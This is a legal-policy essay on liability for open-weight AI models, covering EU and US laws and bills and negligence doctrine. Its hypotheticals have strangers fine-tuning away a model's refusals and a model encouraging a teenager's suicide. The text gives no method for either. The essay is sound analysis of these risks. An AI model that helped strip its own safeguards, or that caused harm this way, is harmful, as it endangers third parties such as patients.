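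European legislators have also made allowances for open-source developers, and other American laws spare small developers without mentioning openness.

| Law | Who gets relief | What decides it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Developers of free and open-source software | The licence, and whether they act commercially | Claims based on fault; liability of a business that builds the software into its product |
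| EU AI Act | Providers of open-source general-purpose models | The licence, what they publish, and whether they charge | Copyright duties; full duties for models with systemic risk |
| California's Digital Age Assurance Act | Distributors of operating systems | The licence | Duties on app stores and application developers |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Developers who license their systems to others | What they know about an identifiable licensee | Marking, notices and reports |
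| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Smaller developers, open or closed | Computing power and revenue | Safety and reporting duties on large developers |

Only the directive deals directly with compensation. Under Article 2(2), it does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Union explains in recital 14 that it did not want to hamper innovation or research. Posting software on an open repository counts as putting it on the market only if the person does so commercially, and non-profit organisations are in principle exempt.

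The patient may still have a claim despite the exclusion. If a business builds the volunteers' translation model into an app and sells it to clinics, recital 15 allows the patient to claim against that business, though not against the volunteers, for a defect in the model. This is sensible under Calabresi's test because the business chose a medical use, could have tested the model for it, and can spread the cost of insurance among its customers. If the clinic downloads the model directly, however, there is no such business to claim against. The patient then has to rely on national fault-based law, which the directive leaves in place and which may make the volunteers liable if they were careless.

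A model with published weights may still not qualify for the exemption. Recital 14 describes software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may run, change and redistribute. Meta's Llama 3.2 would probably not meet that description because its licence is restrictive. The recital also does not define a model's "source code". People run and modify the weights, but the weights do not show how the developer made the model, which is much of what source code is for.

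The AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, notes that these providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers of those models must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights. A non-profit laboratory that published a very large model could therefore be subject to all of the AI Act's duties but remain outside the product liability directive. inno3 complains that the exemptions in European law overlap but do not match, which is hard on small projects that lack the resources to study each one.

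California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain no exemption for open models. SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and puts its main duties on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for "use, modification, copying", which covers publishing weights. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on a new model when they release it, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow the same approach. A developer can do most of this before or at release, so losing control of the weights afterwards is not much of an obstacle, although the developer may never hear about incidents involving private copies.

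A revenue threshold addresses the volunteers' complaint more precisely than an open-source exemption does, because it protects people who cannot pay for lawyers without favoring a rich company that publishes weights. But SB 53 does not provide compensation for victims either. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the bill's supporters gave up liability provisions to get it passed.

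### Are free weights from a profitable company non-commercial?

The directive's exclusion could be broad or narrow, depending on what counts as a commercial activity. Suppose Alder gives away a model's weights under a free licence and earns its money by selling hosted access to the same model. Alder's lawyers would argue that the court should look only at the download, which is free. inno3 takes a similar view of companies that offer both free and paid versions, writing that the free version in isolation technically falls within the exemptions.

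The directive's recitals count against this view. Under Recital 26, supply can be commercial even when it is free, as when products are handed out in a sponsoring campaign. Recital 14 treats software as commercial if the supplier takes personal data in exchange, unless it uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. If Alder asks for a name and email address before each download and gives them to its sales team, it will probably lose the exclusion for that reason alone.

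Even without the form, Alder's release looks commercial. Companies publish weights for business reasons, such as attracting developers, selling computing power or weakening a competitor that charges for access. Masnick explains that Chinese companies publish theirs because it may be the best way to win users from the American leaders. Most of these Chinese companies also sell hosted access. The reason for protecting volunteers doesn't apply to Alder either, because it has revenue, can buy insurance and can spread the cost of an injury across its paying customers. A court should therefore treat such a release as commercial, though no court has yet had to decide the point under the new directive.

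inno3 raises some harder cases, including a foundation that lives on large corporate donations and a programmer whose employer pays for time spent on a free project. The recitals give the programmer's employer some help, because they say that contributing to free software developed outside a commercial activity does not amount to putting it on the market. The foundation is more difficult. If its donors are the same companies that sell products based on its model, it may be doing their product development under another name.

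If this reading is right, the exclusion protects universities, hobbyists and real charities, but most companies that publish powerful models remain liable for defects and do not get the broad exemption that some of them want.

### Is this charity immunity again?

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) objects to any exemption based on openness. Choi thinks both sides have wasted effort arguing about which models count as "open source", since both assumed that the label brings immunity from liability. In Choi's view, that assumption draws on the theory of charitable immunity, which American law has discredited.

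From the late nineteenth century, many American courts refused to let people sue charities. A patient injured by a careless nurse at a charitable hospital could recover nothing from the hospital, however badly it had behaved. Judges worried that damages would consume money that donors had given for the sick. Critics replied that the rule made injured patients involuntary donors to the hospital. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the immunity in 1942, and most states abandoned it over the following decades.

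Choi compares a developer who gives away a model to the hospital. The gift may be generous and very useful to the public, but the ordinary reasons for requiring people to take care still apply. If society wants more open models, it can subsidize them with grants or computing time, which is fairer than leaving the losses with whoever happens to get hurt.

The best answer to Choi relies on the volunteers' lack of control rather than their generosity. The hospital hired and supervised the nurse and could dismiss one who was careless, whereas the volunteers did not choose the people who altered their model and cannot stop them. An exemption for harm that strangers cause by changing a model would apply equally to a developer who published the weights for selfish reasons, so it resembles the usual rules on causation more than charity immunity.

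That answer doesn't cover mistakes the developer made before release. If the volunteers trained their model on a badly corrupted dictionary and never tried it on a page of ordinary text, the error was theirs, and it could cause harm without anyone else doing anything. The answer also doesn't justify a complete exemption where the developer could easily have foreseen what strangers would do.

The volunteers also have a better historical precedent than Choi's comparison suggests. After the courts had largely abandoned charitable immunity, Congress passed the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997. It generally protects people who volunteer for a non-profit from liability for ordinary carelessness, though not for gross negligence, and it leaves the organisation itself liable. The Act would not protect a hobbyist working alone, or Nvidia, but it shows that a legislature can protect individual volunteers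 without protecting every organisation that gives something away.

Choi and the more moderate supporters of an exemption hold fairly similar views. Choi would require due care but would not impose liability without fault. A developer can meet a duty of care before releasing the weights, and the precautions can be modest when the model is small and the danger slight. American product liability already applies only to commercial sellers, and the EU directive draws a similar line, so volunteers in both places mostly face negligence claims. It is hard to see why they should be exempt from those claims too, unless the cost of defending even a hopeless lawsuit would stop them from publishing. That cost is a real worry, but protection like that in the 1997 Act would be a narrower remedy than immunity for all open models.

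### One test for open and closed models

Anthropic, which declined to sign the open-weights letter, proposed that the main safety duty apply equally to open and closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2026 that the company opposed a ban on open weights and favoured mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models.

Masnick criticizes Anthropic in a Techdirt article whose full headline says the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good", and points out that it has never released an open-weight model. Masnick argues that restrictions on American open models would lead the world's developers to build on Chinese ones. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, since it sells access to hosted models that compete with free ones. But Nvidia and Microsoft have interests on the other side, so motives do little to show which side is right.

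A more serious difficulty with equal testing is that it could block many more open releases than hosted ones. Suppose a hosted model and an open model both give dangerous help with biological weapons when testers remove their refusals. The hosted model's developer can add filters, check customers' identities and release it anyway. The open model's developer does not have that option, and may have to weaken the model or keep it private.

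But the unequal result reflects a real difference, because the hosted model would reach the public with protections that the open one lacks. Exempting the open model would mean less scrutiny for the release that nobody can reverse. The stronger reply to Amodei is that the rule's effect depends on its threshold. If "sufficiently capable" covered only a few of the most powerful models, the rule would not affect the volunteers, but Masnick's complaint would be fair if it covered ordinary models that people adapt for translation or office work. An American rule would also have little power over a foreign company that puts its weights on a foreign website, although it could still bind the American businesses that host or sell the model.

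## The view that the decision to release is itself grounds for liability

A developer has very little control over a model's weights once it has published them, but it does control the decision to publish. Some lawyers think courts should judge that decision like any other risky act. They think a developer that releases weights carelessly should compensate the people who get hurt, even if one person removed the safeguards and another used the model to commit a crime, but that a developer that took reasonable care should owe nothing, however bad the outcome.

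Suppose Alder, the company in the earlier example, publishes a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in computer networks. Alder has trained it to refuse criminal requests. A stranger fine-tunes the refusals away and posts the altered copy. A criminal uses that copy to shut down a hospital's systems, and a patient on a ventilator suffers brain damage. The police never identify the criminal, so the patient sues Alder.

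In the United States the patient would not need a new statute. According to the Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, tort liability applies unless a law provides otherwise, and no law shields software from it. Section 230, which protects websites from claims over what their users post, does not cover software in general.

Ramakrishnan makes the most detailed case for relying on negligence here. Ramakrishnan also co-wrote the article by van der Merwe and colleagues and, with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer for developers and policymakers. Because three of the main works on the subject share an author, their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

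### Why not product liability?

Product liability looks more attractive to the patient because it does not always require proof of carelessness. Courts have also begun to accept that software can be a product. In 2025, a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was a product in a lawsuit against Character Technologies. Ramakrishnan still expects many open releases to fall outside product liability.

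Product liability's main gap is that it covers only commercial sale or distribution. If a developer gives its weights away to promote another part of its business, a court may treat the release as commercial. If the developer is a university with no such motive, product liability almost certainly does not apply. Courts could drop the commercial requirement, but product liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who put the model into a free app could then be liable too.

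Even for a commercial release, product liability tends to direct jurors to the wrong question. Under California's standard instruction on design defects, jurors weigh the benefits of a product's design against its risks and consider whether a safer design was feasible. But a training program found Alder's weights by trial and error, so nobody designed them the way an engineer designs a ladder. The patient's real complaint is that Alder tested the model too little, or that it published it at all.

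Some states also ask whether a product was as safe as its consumers would expect, but this test does little to help bystanders. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer whose product a bomber had used in a bomb. The victim could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Alder's model would easily pass the same test, since it did what its user, the criminal, wanted.

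### Does the developer owe strangers anything?

A negligence claim begins with a duty of care. Alder has no contract with the patient, but it can owe a duty without one. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

The duty can include guarding against other people's crimes. After a man died in the 2001 anthrax attacks, the Florida Supreme Court held that an organisation that keeps anthrax must take care that nobody steals it and uses it to kill. Alder's position is worse in that nobody had to steal its model, but better in that a published model, unlike stolen anthrax, has many honest users.

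Judges can also decide, for policy reasons, that a whole category of defendants owes no duty. American car dealers do not have to check that customers hold a driving licence, although some unlicensed customers will crash. Some courts have protected gun makers from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such lawsuits would be socially undesirable or hard to administer. Alder would ask for similar treatment.

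Some people in the industry think model developers should be exempt from liability for misuse. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2024 that only specific applications should create liability, not the models beneath them. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption for misuse indefensible, but accepts that courts may have to narrow the duty and does not say where its limits should be.

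The result may depend on where the injured person lives. *AI Liability* (2024), a post on a law blog, quotes the RAND report's findings that most American courts will hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling foreseeable harm by somebody else, but that their treatment of AI misuse is uncertain and may differ by state. This is awkward for an open developer because weights on a public website soon reach all fifty states, whereas a gun maker can stop shipping to a state where it is worried about liability.

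### What counts as carelessness

If Alder owed a duty, the patient must show that Alder breached it, for example by skipping tests that other developers run or leaving out a safeguard that would have worked. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, and a breach of a safety statute as even stronger evidence.

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner was careless if the burden of a precaution, B, was less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L:

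B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. For these, the right comparison is between the precaution's cost and the expected loss it prevents.

Suppose, for illustration, that releasing Alder's model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $5 billion loss. The expected loss is $5 billion divided by 1,000, or $5 million. A safeguard that halved the chance would cut the expected loss by $2.5 million. If the safeguard costs $2 million, Alder is careless to leave it out, because it costs less than the loss it would be expected to prevent.

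Suppose that the people most likely to cause harm remove the safeguard, so that it cuts the risk by only a tenth. It still costs $2 million but saves only $0.5 million, so reasonable care does not require it.

| Invented case | Expected loss without the safeguard | Share of the risk it removes | Expected loss prevented | Does care require spending $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard stays in place | $5 million | Half | $2.5 million | Yes |
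| Users strip it out | $5 million | A tenth | $0.5 million | No |
| Users strip it out, but the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 | $50 million | A tenth | $5 million | Yes |

At the original risk, the safeguard must remove at least 40% of the danger to justify its price. The last row shows that even a weak safeguard can be worth having if the danger is large enough.

In the middle row, Alder's rather strange defence is that it left out the safeguard because it knew people would remove it. The patient can accept this and reply that Alder then also knew it was permanently giving everyone the model's full abilities. This shifts attention from the safeguard to other precautions Alder could have taken, such as keeping the weights private and offering hosted access, or publishing a weaker model.

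A court judging the release itself has to count its benefits. Suppose hosted access would have carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of the same loss, or an expected loss of $0.5 million. Publishing the weights then adds $4.5 million to the expected loss. If openness is worth $20 million more than hosted access to Alder, researchers, businesses and the public, the release was reasonable, and Alder owes nothing even if the disaster happens. If it is worth only $3 million more, the release was careless.

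That calculation includes benefits that nobody pays Alder for, which is a large part of why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability. A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model causes but is paid for only some of the good, so it may withhold models that would do more good than harm.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, doubts that releasing a model can itself be negligent. In Weil's view, courts ask whether the defendant took enough precautions while carrying out an activity, not whether it should have undertaken the activity, so a negligence claim fails if no known precaution would have prevented the model's dangerous behaviour.

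Ramakrishnan answers with cases in which judges did consider whether the defendant should have gone ahead. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company's duty ranges from giving warnings to keeping a drug off the market. In a 1951 English case about a woman struck by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without substantial risk to others, they should not play there at all.

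These cases establish the principle, but they also suggest that the patient will seldom win on it. The Pennsylvania court was describing a drug too harmful for anyone to take, but most models have many harmless uses. The woman in the cricket case lost because batsmen hit balls out of the ground so rarely that the club could reasonably ignore the danger.

A negligence rule can also encourage care when a disaster would cost more than the developer owns. In one of Ramakrishnan's hypotheticals, a catastrophe would cost $200 billion and the developer has $5 billion. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, while an advanced programme costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% chance. Under strict liability, the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so spending the extra $40 million on the advanced programme would save it only $25 million in expected damages.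 It will therefore choose the basic programme, even though the advanced one would reduce expected harm to the public by $1 billion.

Under negligence, a developer that buys the advanced programme may owe nothing if the catastrophe happens. That removes its expected liability of $50 million, so the extra $40 million is worth spending. But the example's comprehensive programme costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. It would reduce the expected harm to the public by another $800 million, yet no threat of damages would make it worth buying for a company worth $5 billion.

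Carelessness may be easier to prove when nobody has altered the model. Suppose a teenager downloads Alder's original weights and the model encourages the teenager to commit suicide. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from behaviour that bad, without further evidence. American courts already allow a similar inference from some accidents, but an older version of the rule requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, and a developer that had published its weights would not meet that requirement. A newer version requires only that such accidents ordinarily result from the negligence of people like the defendant. Ramakrishnan prefers the newer version because whether a developer kept control reveals little about whether it took care.

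### When a later crime breaks the chain

The patient must also prove that the attack would not have happened without Alder's carelessness, which may be hard if the criminal could have used another model. Alder will argue that it is not responsible for what two strangers chose to do after the release, and that the crime was a superseding cause.

This argument often fails when the crime is what the defendant should have guarded against, since a duty to guard against crime would otherwise have little effect. A hotel that gives a room key to anybody who asks cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the risk of burglary is the reason to be careful with keys. The Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law that many American judges follow, adopts this rule for crimes whose likelihood made the defendant's conduct negligent.

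Much then depends on whether Alder could have foreseen the misuse. It need only have foreseen the general kind of harm, not this particular hospital or criminal. Alder should have expected someone to remove the model's refusals. Seger and colleagues (2023) warned in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that open release lets malicious people disable safeguards. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, such warnings and developers' own statements about the danger make it easier to argue that misuse was foreseeable. Each published demonstration that safeguards can be removed also makes it harder for later developers to claim they did not expect it.

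The same knowledge can help Alder on safeguards, since it shows that a safeguard might have achieved little, but it weakens Alder's defense of the decision to release.

Alder might fairly say that it did not foresee how good the model would be at hacking. The patient's case is much weaker if careful testing would not have revealed this ability, but ignorance is a weak excuse if Alder skipped the testing.

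Foreseeability does not settle every question of liability, because judges use the word loosely. Van der Merwe and colleagues call the concept "nebulous and pliable" and note that courts sometimes describe an injury as unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay.

Ramakrishnan also hesitates over a case close to Alder's, in which a developer trains its model not to make false accusations, and someone downloads the model, removes that safeguard and posts the altered copy. Ramakrishnan finds it much less clear that the developer should pay for the resulting defamation, and worries that such claims could make open development too expensive. A court might well treat an attack on a hospital differently from a damaged reputation, since judges are more willing to impose a duty to prevent crime when the possible harm is severe. Still, if a leading defender of negligence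 is unsure about removed safeguards, developers and victims have little reason to be confident about how courts would decide these cases.

*AI Liability* quotes the RAND report's advice to release models in ways that minimise the removal of safeguards. The advice is sensible, but a developer that wants to publish its weights may have few ways to follow it.

### Which losses count

Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property, so the injured patient has no difficulty at this stage. If the criminal had emptied bank accounts instead, the victims might have recovered nothing from Alder, because American courts restrict claims for purely financial loss. Courts also restrict claims for emotional harm and have no good way to compensate the public for harms such as election interference.

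Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill part of this gap by requiring developers to guard against a model doing things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them, such as defrauding a customer. This duty would help someone who lost their savings to such a fraud, but judges would have to go well beyond current law to impose it.

### Objections and replies

Jurors would hear the patient's case after the attack, when a 1-in-1,000 chance no longer seems remote. Nobody can check afterwards whether that figure was right, and a tenfold change in it reverses the table's result for the stripped safeguard. The usual reply is that the law asks what a reasonable developer would have known on the day of release. Alder can produce its test results and compare its precautions with those of other developers, and a judge can dismiss a weak claim before it reaches a jury. These protections help,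 but they help a company with good lawyers more than a small laboratory.

A related worry is that courts will undervalue the benefits of openness because they see the injured patient but not the people who benefited. A juror has little idea, for example, what it is worth in dollars for less wealthy organisations to enter AI research, which a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA counted among the benefits of models with widely available weights.

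Ramakrishnan replies that judges already know how to limit negligence liability for the sake of the wider community. In 2023, for example, the California Supreme Court cited the consequences for the community when it held that employers owe no duty to prevent workers from carrying Covid home to their families. Under strict liability, courts would not weigh the benefits.

Some supporters of strict liability would offset this with subsidies, which Choi also suggests as a way to support open models. Ramakrishnan objects that a developer with a general subsidy would still have a reason to remove any useful ability that might lead to a lawsuit. This is a good objection when the decision is which abilities to keep, but a weaker one when it is whether to release the weights, because a government could make the subsidy conditional on release.

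The threat of lawsuits may also discourage safety research. If Alder tests its model, finds that it can attack hospitals and releases it anyway, the patient can use the test report as evidence, and the report may lead to punitive damages. A cynical company might therefore choose not to test. It might even prefer open release to a hosted service, because it would then have no usage records that could connect its model to an attack.

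Negligence partly corrects this, because a court can treat the failure to test, or the choice of a riskier form of release without good reason, as careless in itself. Legislatures could do more. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate risks and counting the investigation as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when developers cause harm they failed to investigate or disclose, but doubts that such changes would be enough. He also wants independent experts or officials to check developers' work before release. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better tool, but has since changed position because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

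Alder could also argue that publishing weights is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on its mushroom encyclopedia, partly out of concern for free speech. The patient would reply that a model, unlike an encyclopedia, can break into a hospital, and that the complaint is about what the model did when somebody ran it. That reply is weaker if the model only explained how to carry out the attack. Ramakrishnan leaves open whether the First Amendment protects a developer whose model gives false advice about mushrooms. A claim for damages at least comes after an injury, so it does not require anyone to get permission before publishing.

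## Bills that keep the releasing developer liable for later versions

The outcome of a negligence claim against Alder over the hospital attack would be uncertain. Legislators can reduce that uncertainty by specifying how far a developer stays liable for copies that others have changed. Several American bills have tried to do so, but none has become law.

### SB 1047 and the derivative model

The best-known attempt was California's SB 1047. It would have applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

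The same duty covered derivative models, which are modified versions of a released model or new models built on it. A copy remained a derivative of the original if someone fine-tuned it with fewer than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Anyone who used more than that and spent over $10 million on the fine-tuning became the developer of a new model and took on the duties for it.

That threshold is 30% of 10<sup>26</sup>, close to the one-third figure in the European Commission's guidelines. In Europe, a modifier below the threshold does not become a provider, whereas in California the original developer would have remained responsible for an altered copy below it. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than the threshold, so Alder would have had to take reasonable care against it before release.

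SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Open-source developers feared that this would outlaw open release, since they cannot shut down copies that other people run. Legislators responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. The final bill therefore based the shutdown duty on control over copies after release, while the duty of care applied when the developer still controlled the release itself and covered even versions the developer would never see.

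Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, so the veto is weak evidence about the rule on derivatives. The bill would not have helped the injured patient much, because it relied on the state's Attorney General to sue.

### The ARCH Act

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two template bills that any state legislature can adopt. The stricter one, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), would make the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable models) strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

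The ARCH Act declares that the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model is itself an abnormally dangerous activity. This avoids the courts' usual objection that the dangerous object has left its maker's control. Alder would be liable because it released the model, and losing control of the model later would be no defence.

Harm is catastrophic if it includes any one of the following:

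- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of something else vital to the state's security, economy, health or safety
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

The deaths or injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models, so a hundred unrelated dosing errors could qualify. With an open model, though, someone would have to notice that a hundred deaths in different hospitals all involved copies of the same weights, and nobody monitors private copies.

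The patient on the ventilator probably couldn't sue under the Act. One brain injury is far below the numerical thresholds, so the claim would depend on whether shutting down a single hospital counts as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. An attack on every hospital in the state would be a much easier case. The Act lets "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue. Because one person can't suffer a hundred deaths, a court would presumably read this to include anyone hurt in a catastrophe.

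### Who is exempt?

Only a "frontier AI developer" can be liable under the ARCH Act, meaning someone who has conducted or directed a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and who develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The number is in square brackets in the template, so a state can choose another. In a one-page summary, the Future of Life Institute (2026) gives OpenAI and Meta as examples. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so open developers are among the intended targets.

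Deployers, distributors, cloud companies and ordinary users are exempt as long as they are independent of the developer. The stranger who removed the refusals from Alder's model is also exempt, because the fine-tuning used far too little computing power to void the exemption. The exemption covers only liability under the Act, so victims could still sue the stranger for negligence if they knew who it was.

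This reverses the view that liability should pass to whoever modifies a model. According to the Act's findings, businesses further down the chain have little ability to test or safeguard the underlying model, and none of them could absorb or insure a catastrophic loss alone. That is a good reason to spare a clinic that bought an app, but a much weaker reason to spare someone who deliberately produced a dangerous copy. Alder could not use the Act to recover part of its payment from that person, because the Act allows contribution claims only between frontier developers.

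If a second large company had done major further training on Alder's model and released the result, both would be jointly and severally liable. A court would then divide the loss between them according to how much each contributed to the harm. The Act excludes contributions so remote that no reasonable jury could regard them as a legal cause.

The computing threshold may also miss dangerous open models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each weight in use and each token of text. A model that uses a trillion weights for every token, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need

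6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations,

which is just under the threshold. Many recent models use only a small share of their weights at a time. If this one used 50 billion, its training would take 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a twentieth of the threshold. A developer that had never conducted a larger run would not be liable under the Act, however dangerous its model turned out to be.

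### Does the open-weight clause widen or narrow the rule?

The ARCH Act's general rule, in section 5(b), makes a frontier developer strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model". Under a separate rule in section 5(d), a developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm caused by any deployment of the released model, or by any model derived from it, if the harm occurs within five years of release.

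The second clause, on open-weight models, may treat open developers more gently than hosted ones. It has a foreseeability requirement and a five-year limit, and the general rule has neither. Although the clause expressly covers derivatives, the Act's definition of the "chain of development" already includes the developer of a base model and any developer that released the weights.

Suppose Alder publishes its weights in March 2028 and a criminal uses an altered copy to shut down a state's power grid in April 2033. The attack falls one month outside the time limit in the open-weight clause, section 5(d). Alder would argue that this specific clause displaces the general one, section 5(b), because the two limits in 5(d) would otherwise serve no purpose. Courts often accept that kind of argument. The victims would reply that section 5(d) contains no statement that it is the only rule for open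 models, and that they are suing under section 5(b).

The victims could also argue that the open-weight clause covers cases the general rule does not. The general rule covers harm caused by a frontier model, whereas the open-weight clause covers harm caused by any model derived from the release. Suppose somebody uses Alder's model to train a much smaller one that is not a frontier model but is still good at attacking power stations. The general rule might not cover the smaller model, but the open-weight clause would. On this reading, the clause's limits apply only to derivatives that the general rule misses.

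Alder's reading seems somewhat better, because the clause is headed "Open-Weight Releases" and covers every deployment of the released model, including unaltered copies. But the drafting is loose enough that a court could adopt either reading. The clause also refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the Act never properly defines. A state that adopts the template could settle which reading applies by adding "in addition to subsection (b)" or "instead of subsection (b)".

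There is a reasonable case for a time limit. Five years after release, a model may be so outdated that criminals have better tools, and insurers can price a risk more easily if it ends on a known date. However, developers could still be sued after the five years end, because the limit applies to when the harm occurs. Victims then have six years from discovering their injury to sue, so an attack at the end of the fifth year could lead to a lawsuit almost eleven years after release.

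Giving the limit only to the developer that cannot withdraw its model is harder to justify. If the general rule sets no limit on liability for hosted models, a developer worried about distant claims has a small reason to prefer open release.

The foreseeability requirement will probably protect Alder less than the five-year limit. Alder can hardly call the removal of refusals unforeseeable. If its tests showed that the model could attack networks, it should have foreseen the attack too. The requirement would help Alder more if somebody later found a dangerous ability that no test available in 2028 could have revealed.

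### The product liability bill

The second template, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers more ordinary injuries, so the patient could sue without showing that the attack was a catastrophe. It declares a frontier model to be a product and its developer to be the manufacturer, which would end the argument over whether software counts as a product. The patient would still have to prove that the model was defective.

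In its summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) describes the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. The bill itself is stricter than that. Alder would have to prove three things:

1. The change materially affected the model's capabilities, behaviour or risk profile.
2. Alder could not reasonably have foreseen that kind of change when it released the model or last updated it.
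3. The change was the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count.

If Alder succeeds, the person who altered the model becomes its manufacturer for that harm. Alder bears the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. This matters when the modifier is anonymous and nobody kept records of the fine-tuning, because the missing evidence then hurts the developer's case, whereas under the usual rule it could hurt the patient's.

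Under the bill, routine fine-tuning never counts as a substantial alteration, and neither does any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Alder knew, or should have known, that publishing its weights would let people remove the refusals, so the exception for substantial alterations does not protect it in the hospital case.

Whether the exception applies depends largely on how generally a court describes the modification. If the court asks whether Alder should have known that people would fine-tune the model, the answer is always yes, and an open developer can never use the exception. If it asks whether Alder should have known that someone would teach the model a particular new skill, the exception can still apply in some cases. Suppose a modifier trains the model on secret data from a weapons laboratory, giving it knowledge that Alder never had.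 Alder could fairly say that it foresaw fine-tuning but not training on such data. The second approach seems better, since under the first the exception would almost never cover a model that anyone may alter.

As under the EU directive, the more Alder learns before release about how people might change its model, the fewer changes it can call unforeseeable. But the phrase "should have known" means that Alder gains nothing by choosing not to investigate.

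### Losing control as evidence of a defect

The bill gives courts a list of factors for deciding whether a model was defective, and several concern safeguards that open release removes. Courts would consider whether the developer monitored the model after deployment and had a process for updating or withdrawing it. They would also consider whether the model's refusals were reasonably robust against removal through fine-tuning, and whether the developer tested for such removal "where weights are or may be released".

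Under this bill, the loss of continuing control can count towards a finding of defect. Alder could not defend itself by saying that it was unable to monitor private copies, because the patient would reply that Alder chose a form of release that made monitoring impossible. But these are factors, not absolute requirements, so a court could still decide that the model was safe enough without them.

Courts must ask whether a person could have understood, directed and stopped the model's operation in time to prevent the harm. This factor may help an open developer, because someone who runs a copy on their own machine can stop it without asking the developer. If a model deletes a company's files by mistake, the company's ability to halt it counts in Alder's favour. But the ability to stop the model is useless when the person running the copy is the attacker.

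A more awkward rule requires developers to keep logs of model behaviour and incident reports for six years, and lets a court assume the worst on any issue where records are missing. Alder has no logs from a private copy because none were ever sent to it. A sensible judge would not hold that against Alder, but the bill does not prohibit it.

Small modifiers face more risk under the product liability bill than under the ARCH Act. The ARCH Act's definition of a frontier developer requires both a very large training run and a frontier model. The product liability bill uses almost the same words but joins the two conditions with "or", so anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model qualifies. A hobbyist with a fine-tuned copy arguably does all three.

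The "or" might be a slip, because the bill's findings describe a small number of developers who control the most powerful models. It does have the benefit of covering a dangerous model trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A separate definition for developers who train efficiently would be a better way to do that, because a hobbyist wouldn't have to keep six years of test results.

Distributors and deployers can also be liable for a defective model to the extent that they were a proximate cause of the harm. The bill would apply to injuries that occur after it takes effect, even if the developer released the model years earlier, and it has no five-year cut-off. It doesn't settle whether weights that a university releases for free count as commercially distributed.

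### The AI LEAD Act

In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would let injured people sue AI developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, or a dangerous defect. Its sponsors were thinking mainly of chatbots and children. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office, Durbin accused technology companies of designing chatbots to protect their profits instead of their users. This focus on chatbots may explain why the bill has no clause on open weights.

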